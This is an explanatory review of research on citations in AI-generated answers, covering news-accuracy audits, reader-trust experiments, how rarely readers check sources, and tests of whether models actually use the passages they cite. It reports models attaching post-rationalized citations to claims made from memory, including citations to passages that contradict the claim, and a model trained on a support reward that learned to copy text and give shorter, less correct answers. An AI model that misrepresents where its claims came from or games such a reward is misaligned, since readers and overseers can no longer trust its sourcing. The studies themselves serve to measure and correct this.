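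The journalists found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, one that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems, which AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* describes as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. The EBU (2025) reported that Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

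Serious sourcing problems were more common than major accuracy problems, so at least 11% of the answers had bad sourcing but no major factual error. An audit that measured only sourcing or only accuracy would have assessed the same answers differently.

Two cases from the *Toolkit* show that opening a cited source can expose an error or appear to confirm it. When asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Pope Francis, who had died. The page it cited correctly named Leo XIV, so a reader who opened it would have caught the mistake. Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited an outdated 2023 story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. A reader who opened that story would have found the same claims, and would have had to notice the date to catch the error.

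The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want AI companies to be accountable for how they use the news. The full EBU report acknowledges improvements since an earlier BBC study, though the two are not directly comparable. The following summer, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 2025 figures. It also reported that 10% of people use chatbots for news, so the audience for such answers is already large.

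### Do citations raise trust?

When Nakano and colleagues presented WebGPT, they warned that citations can make an answer look more authoritative than it is. Researchers tested this effect on readers in two experiments in spring 2024.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own choice. The chatbot answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations depending on the participant's group. Citations were either "valid", meaning the top Google results for the text of the answer, or "random", meaning links from other participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

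Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. According to the paper's abstract, trust increased even when the citations were random, but the regression gives weaker support for this. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and randomness reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 for random citations over none. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the standard error of that gain is roughly 0.1, so the true effect could well be zero. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes all of these results look more certain than they are.

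The participants therefore discounted random links to some extent. But links to pages about someone else's question are easy to spot, and most bad citations in real tools are much closer to the subject.

Li and Aral (2025) ran a far larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, with 4,927 American adults. They collected real answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. The other groups saw different designs. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for five qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings to measure trust.

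References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects are statistically significant but small. The effect on trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with about a sixth for valid citations in the experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments at random, chance alone produced such a gap in trust about 3% of the time.

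#### Faulty references

Li and Aral also made faulty links for seven of the nine questions. Five of the links were broken, and two led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the reference group saw the faulty link on three of these seven questions, chosen at random. Trust in answers with a faulty link was 0.02 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated.

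That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. The researchers replaced only one link in each altered answer and left the rest unchanged, so the result shows only that readers don't react to one bad link. The lower ratings for random citations in the smaller experiment suggest that an answer would gain less trust if every link were bad.

Two of Google's answers were faulty before anyone altered them, and one of these is a more realistic test than the altered answers. The answer about how governments fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher spending and tax cuts, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer, although the title alone could have alerted a careful reader. This result could be due to chance, since there were nine questions and several comparisons for each. References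 made no significant difference to trust in the other faulty answer, which was about how often adults need vaccines.

### How often readers open the sources

The best evidence on everyday behavior comes from a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of their visits to those pages.

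People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but the study was observational and can't show that the overviews caused them.

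The 1% figure may be slightly low. The researchers collected the overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. They also counted a click only if it led to one of the first three cited sources and was the person's next step. Most searches probably don't call for checking, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless.

People checked more often in experiments, where they knew that someone was interested in their judgement. Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that participants checked citations, by hovering over the number to see the web address, in 9.8% of the answers that had any. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. Even then, the students hovered over only about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked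 on about 12%, and they engaged less with the other chatbots' references. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but people who are asked to judge accuracy should check more than they do in daily life.

Surveys give higher numbers because they count people who click rather than answers that lead to a click. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. That is compatible with a rate of 1% per answer, since someone who clicks once a week can truthfully say they click through. In the experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, although they left nine in ten answers unchecked.

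Professionals may not be much more careful about citations. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about the references in scientific papers. Of 30 peer reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Of 75 authors, 13 had cited papers suggested by an AI system without reading them. The samples are small and the answers are self-reported, but people are more likely to hide such habits than to invent them.

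### Can readers check for themselves?

Developers and auditors often defend citations by saying that readers can check the sources. Thoppilan and colleagues made a similar argument for LaMDA. Liu and colleagues write that verifiability lets users decide for themselves whether to trust a statement, but add that users may not check.

For this to protect a reader from a claim that its source doesn't support, the reader has to open the source and then notice the mismatch. If readers open the source for a share o of such claims, and notice the problem in a share d of those cases, the share they catch is

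$$\text{caught} = o \times d.$$

Readers who open one source in ten and notice every mismatch catch 10% of the bad citations. If they open sources at the rate in the Pew data, they catch 1%.

Readers will also miss some mismatches in the citations they do check. The links in research reports nearly always lead to a relevant page, so readers can't spot a mismatch at a glance, and finding the passage takes time. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes to rate an answer and check its citations. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who had references spent only about six seconds longer on each question than people who had none. They spent the most time on the first question, but even there, a faulty link made no significant difference to their trust.

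#### Selective checking

A defender can reply that readers don't need to check everything, because they can focus on claims that seem doubtful or important. They would then open a larger share of the bad citations than of citations overall. There is some evidence for this. Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They suggest that doubt prompted the checking, although the checking may instead have caused the doubt.

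Checking citations also seems to help the readers who do it. Participants who looked at random citations trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citations (7.55 and 7.73, not a significant difference). *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which sources made people more confident in a chatbot's answers. Those who verified the sources got better at judging when to rely on an answer, but some still relied on wrong answers.

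Selective checking catches errors only when they look doubtful. The claim about the first direct image of an exoplanet sounds plausible for a new telescope, so a reader has no reason to single it out, and fluent answers contain many errors of this kind. The experiments also don't show how often people check citations when the answer matters to them, because the participants had nothing at stake. Someone deciding about a medical treatment may well check far more than 10% of the citations.

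#### Checking on behalf of others

Another reply is that only a few people need to check citations, because a journalist or researcher who finds bad ones can warn everyone else. All the audits above were possible only because the answers named their sources. Making such checks possible is a good reason to require citations, even if most readers ignore them.

But the benefit to an individual reader is limited. When someone corrects a badly sourced sentence on Wikipedia, everybody who reads the article later sees the correction. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a reader who finds a mistake protects only herself, unless the developer acts on her report. An audit can show that about half of a model's citations fail, but she still has to check whether a particular citation does.

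Readers who check a citation also depend on the quality of the page they open, as the outdated NATO story shows. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports an audit of four generative search engines in which detection software flagged as AI-generated about 16% of the unique sources the engines cited. The share was highest for questions about the environment. Such software makes mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, but a reader who opens one of these pages may be checking one model's claim against another model's text.

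#### Making checks cheaper

Most readers won't spend four minutes on an answer, so developers could make citations easier to check. Ouyang and Narechania observed students hovering over references more often than clicking on them. A preview showing the supporting passage, like the verified quotes in GopherCite, would put the evidence where readers already look. It would have exposed ChatGPT's error about the Pope if the software had picked the right passage.

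Software could also do some of the checking and display the result. Li and Aral tested a version of this by coloring statements orange if there was conflicting evidence online and green if they had valid references. The highlights lowered trust in the answers by 0.16 points, while references raised it by 0.09. Trust was lower still when the answer had only orange highlights. People also spent about five seconds less on each question, so they may have relied on the colors instead of looking into the matter themselves. The experiment measured trust in the answer as a whole, so it does not show whether the highlights led people to doubt the right sentences.

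## Whether the model used the source it cites

A reader who opens a citation can check whether the page supports the claim, but not whether the model used the page to produce it. GopherCite, for example, wrote each answer before choosing a quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not claim that the quotation explained the answer. But GopherCite already had the retrieved page in its input when it wrote the answer, so the answer may have come from that page, or from Gopher's training, with the page supplying only a matching sentence. The post-hoc systems that Bohnet and colleagues tested looked for a paragraph only after the answer was written, so that paragraph can't have produced the answer.

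### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

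Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another stating that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model produces "Berlin" from its training and then cites the first document because it matches, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. A model that matches only the word "Berlin" might cite the nightlife document instead, and that citation would be both post-rationalized and wrong.

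To tell these cases apart, researchers change the documents and observe what happens to the answer or the citation.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took their questions from Natural Questions and ran the experiment in four steps.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and cites passages for particular phrases.
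2. The researchers copy one of these phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The altered passage contains no new information about the question, so a model that cites what it used should not cite it. Yet Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases where the model had identified the passage as relevant but had not cited it before, 55% where it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% where the passage was chosen at random.

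The paper's headline finding, that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, comes from altering relevant passages that the model had not cited. It measures how often the model then cited an altered passage, not what share of its ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The percentages also exclude the roughly one-third of answers that did not repeat the phrase. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage in addition to the original one.

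Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added words don't change how the model arrives at its answer. Checking that would require looking inside the model.

### The experiment with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original citation to cite the altered passage. From each sentence they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters.

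In one test, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in the film "The Dark Knight". It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a Batman cartoon's plot summary, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

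A raw count of such cases can mislead, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore also measured how often it cited the same passage without the planted words, and subtracted:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted}).$$

For passages that the original answer did not cite, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so it would give the same answer. For passages that the original answer had already cited for another sentence, the second term is 100%. The table shows both conditions, and its last three columns count a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer.

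| Dataset | Uncited passage: effect (points) | Already cited: planted (%) | Already cited: not planted (%) | Already cited: effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 84.1 | 100 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 78.9 | 100 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 82.0 | 100 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 89.6 | 100 | −10.4 |

Khan and Bhuyan selected the already-cited passages because the model cited them, and planting words made the model cite them slightly less often than in the control. The 79% to 90% for these passages is therefore not evidence of post-rationalization, though it would look overwhelming without the control. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 points. Only RAGTruth had enough questions to make that estimate reliable.

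The control doesn't explain why the rate for relevant but uncited passages fell from 57% to 14% on Natural Questions, since it subtracts nothing there. The two experiments used different models and citation formats. Khan and Bhuyan also kept the answers that did not repeat the planted phrase. They had found that models repeat such phrases in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody plants anything, so repetition doesn't show that planting worked.

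The researchers point out that a citation might also move because the model is following its instructions, though clumsily. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the answer. For example, "Heath Ledger plays the" breaks off before naming a role, but at the end of a passage about the Joker it nearly states the answer. The researchers did not check by hand how many cases were like this.

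#### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded all three agents for final answers that matched a reference answer, and it also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. None of these rewards depended on citations.

None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch had rates of unfaithful citation close to the original model's on every dataset. R-Search had higher rates on all four, and the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

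The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions that is half the original rate of post-rationalization, so training that reduced the rate by a third would probably have gone unnoticed. The agents also had to answer from five supplied passages instead of running their own searches, so a benefit that depends on choosing what to read would not have shown up.

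### Removing or changing the evidence

Another approach identifies the text that caused a statement by removing parts of the context. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this "contributive" attribution and distinguishes it from "corroborative" attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, contributive attribution should find that sentence, even though corroborative attribution may find no support for the claim.

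ContextCite first splits the context into sentences. It then removes random sets of them, and each time computes how probable the model's original statement still is. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and let $p(v)$ be the resulting probability of the statement. The method fits a simple linear model,

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

and uses the weight $w_i$ as the score for sentence i. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds of removal were enough. The scores also helped Llama-3-8B check its own answers, because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole context.

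Removing a passage tests whether the model needed it, which is not quite the same as whether the model used it. The tourist brochure gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened. If removing the brochure lowers the probability of "1932" from 90% to 30%, the brochure contributed to the answer. If the probability falls only to 88%, the model may have ignored the brochure, or it may have read the date there but been able to produce it from training or from another page.

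#### Replacing a fact with a false one

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory, meaning what the model learned in training. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask again. If the model gives the false number, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original, it answered from memory. They discard most cases in which the answer contains neither number or both.

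When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model gave the correct year, 1037, and still cited two of them.

Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classified answers came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate mostly rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they drew from the passages.

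These rates depend on the details of the test. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unedited, so "2016" still appeared in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change probably gives the fairest estimate.

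Automatic checks had trouble identifying claims the model made from memory. Abbas and colleagues report that ContextCite did no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B, and neither did entailment models on any of the six. They explain the entailment models' failure by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't be the explanation in this test, because the edited passages contradicted every claim from memory, and an accurate check of support would have caught them all. The argument does hold for unedited passages, where a remembered claim that matches its source will pass even an accurate check.

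#### How the model picks a citation

Replacing a date shows where the answer came from. Planting words is a separate test of how the model picks a citation, since a model could get its answer from one passage and still choose the citation by matching words.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of this inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and measured how this changed its tendency to add a citation. Much depended on whether the same name occurred in the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive parts. They suggest that the decision to cite may run in parallel with producing the answer. The evidence covers one model and very simple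 questions, but it fits the way four planted words could move a citation to a cartoon.

### Rewarding citations in training

If rewards for correct answers leave citations unchanged, developers can reward the citations themselves. Most recent attempts reward citations that support the claims they are attached to. *DR Tulu* (2025), for instance, has a language model judge how well the cited text supports each claim and whether that text is relevant. *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains a system that works with images as well as text, found that citation precision rose slightly when training included no citation reward and clearly more when it did.

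*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for cited evidence with one for correct answers. The method breaks a complex question into single facts, and an agent that finds the right answer earns extra credit for each fact that its cited pages support and that connects to the answer. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, the larger agent trained this way scored 24.8%, compared with 18.9% for an agent rewarded only for correct answers. The judge reads text that the agent retrieved, so the agent can't earn credit for a page it never saw, but it can still earn credit for a page that had no effect on its answer.

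Rewarding a model for supported sentences can also make its answers worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of its sentences that the passages support. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of text copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. The answers also contained the correct facts less often. A copied sentence almost certainly came from the passages, so the model may well have become more faithful even though its answers were less useful.

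Pham and colleagues fixed the problem by giving credit only to supported sentences that the model had not copied and that said more than the question did. Across four models and five datasets, this typically led the models to write 38% fewer unsupported sentences of their own and 46% more supported ones. The study measured these improvements in support but didn't test whether the models had used the passages.

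The reward that comes closest to faithfulness is in *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea of context removal. Let C be the whole context, E the cited sentences, and R the model's statement. The reward is

$$\log p(R \mid E) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E).$$

The reward for a citation is high when the statement remains probable given only the cited sentences and becomes improbable without them. Training on this reward raised the model's citation score, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.9 on a benchmark of long documents. Also choosing the best of several candidate citations raised the score to 79.1.

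However, GPT-4o computed that score by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so Chuang and colleagues rewarded something close to use of the source but measured support. Abbas and colleagues later tested each half of the reward as a way to identify claims made from memory, and both worked only weakly. SelfCite may have made citations more faithful, but its results don't establish that.

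Khan and Bhuyan propose using their own test in training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows planted words, but they didn't try it. A model trained this way might just learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, so evaluators would need a different test to find out whether it had become more faithful.

### Should a reader care?

A reader who only wants to know when the bridge opened could object that it doesn't matter whether the model used the source it cites. If a reliable document gives the date, the reader has good evidence for it, however the model arrived at its answer. People often work this way too. A historian may remember a date and then look up a reference for it, and the reference is just as strong.

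For a single well-supported claim, this objection seems right. An official record of the bridge's opening confirms the date whether the model read it before or after answering, although Abbas and colleagues suggest that a passage can't confirm a claim it did not produce. The objection is weaker when the model has many pages to choose from. A model that has already settled on 1932 may cite the brochure and ignore nine pages that give 1934.

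Whether a system uses the sources it cites also affects the answers it will give later. Suppose two systems answer the same hundred questions about tax rules correctly, with full support for every answer. The first reads the rules from the pages it cites, and the second recalls them and attaches matching pages. When the rules change and the pages are updated, the first gives the new rules, while the second gives the old ones and cites pages that contradict them. If the pages disappear, the second may keep answering from memory and cite whatever looks closest. Scores for truth and support on the original questions could not have predicted either failure, because both systems scored perfectly.

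The experiments support part of this reply. When the passages were altered, some models repeated what they had learned in training and cited passages that contradicted it. Abbas and colleagues also asked the questions without any passages. Depending on the model, it gave the same value for 33% to 84% of the claims it had made from memory, compared with 10% to 60% of those it had taken from the passages. The first figure was higher for every model. So how a model arrived at a claim gives some indication of what it will do when sources are missing.

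The information is limited, though. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. This test also detects use by making the sources wrong, so it measures the failure directly instead of predicting it. To show that faithfulness predicts failures, researchers would have to measure it while the sources are intact, then remove or corrupt the sources and see whether the less faithful systems do worse. None of these studies did that. For now, a developer worried about missing or wrong sources should test the system under both conditions.

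Faithfulness can also mislead a reader when the source is wrong, as the answer about the 1967 iPhone shows. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, gave both the false value from the passages and the value it had learned, with a warning that the source looked wrong. Such answers are better for readers because they show that the value needs checking, but smaller models almost never gave them.
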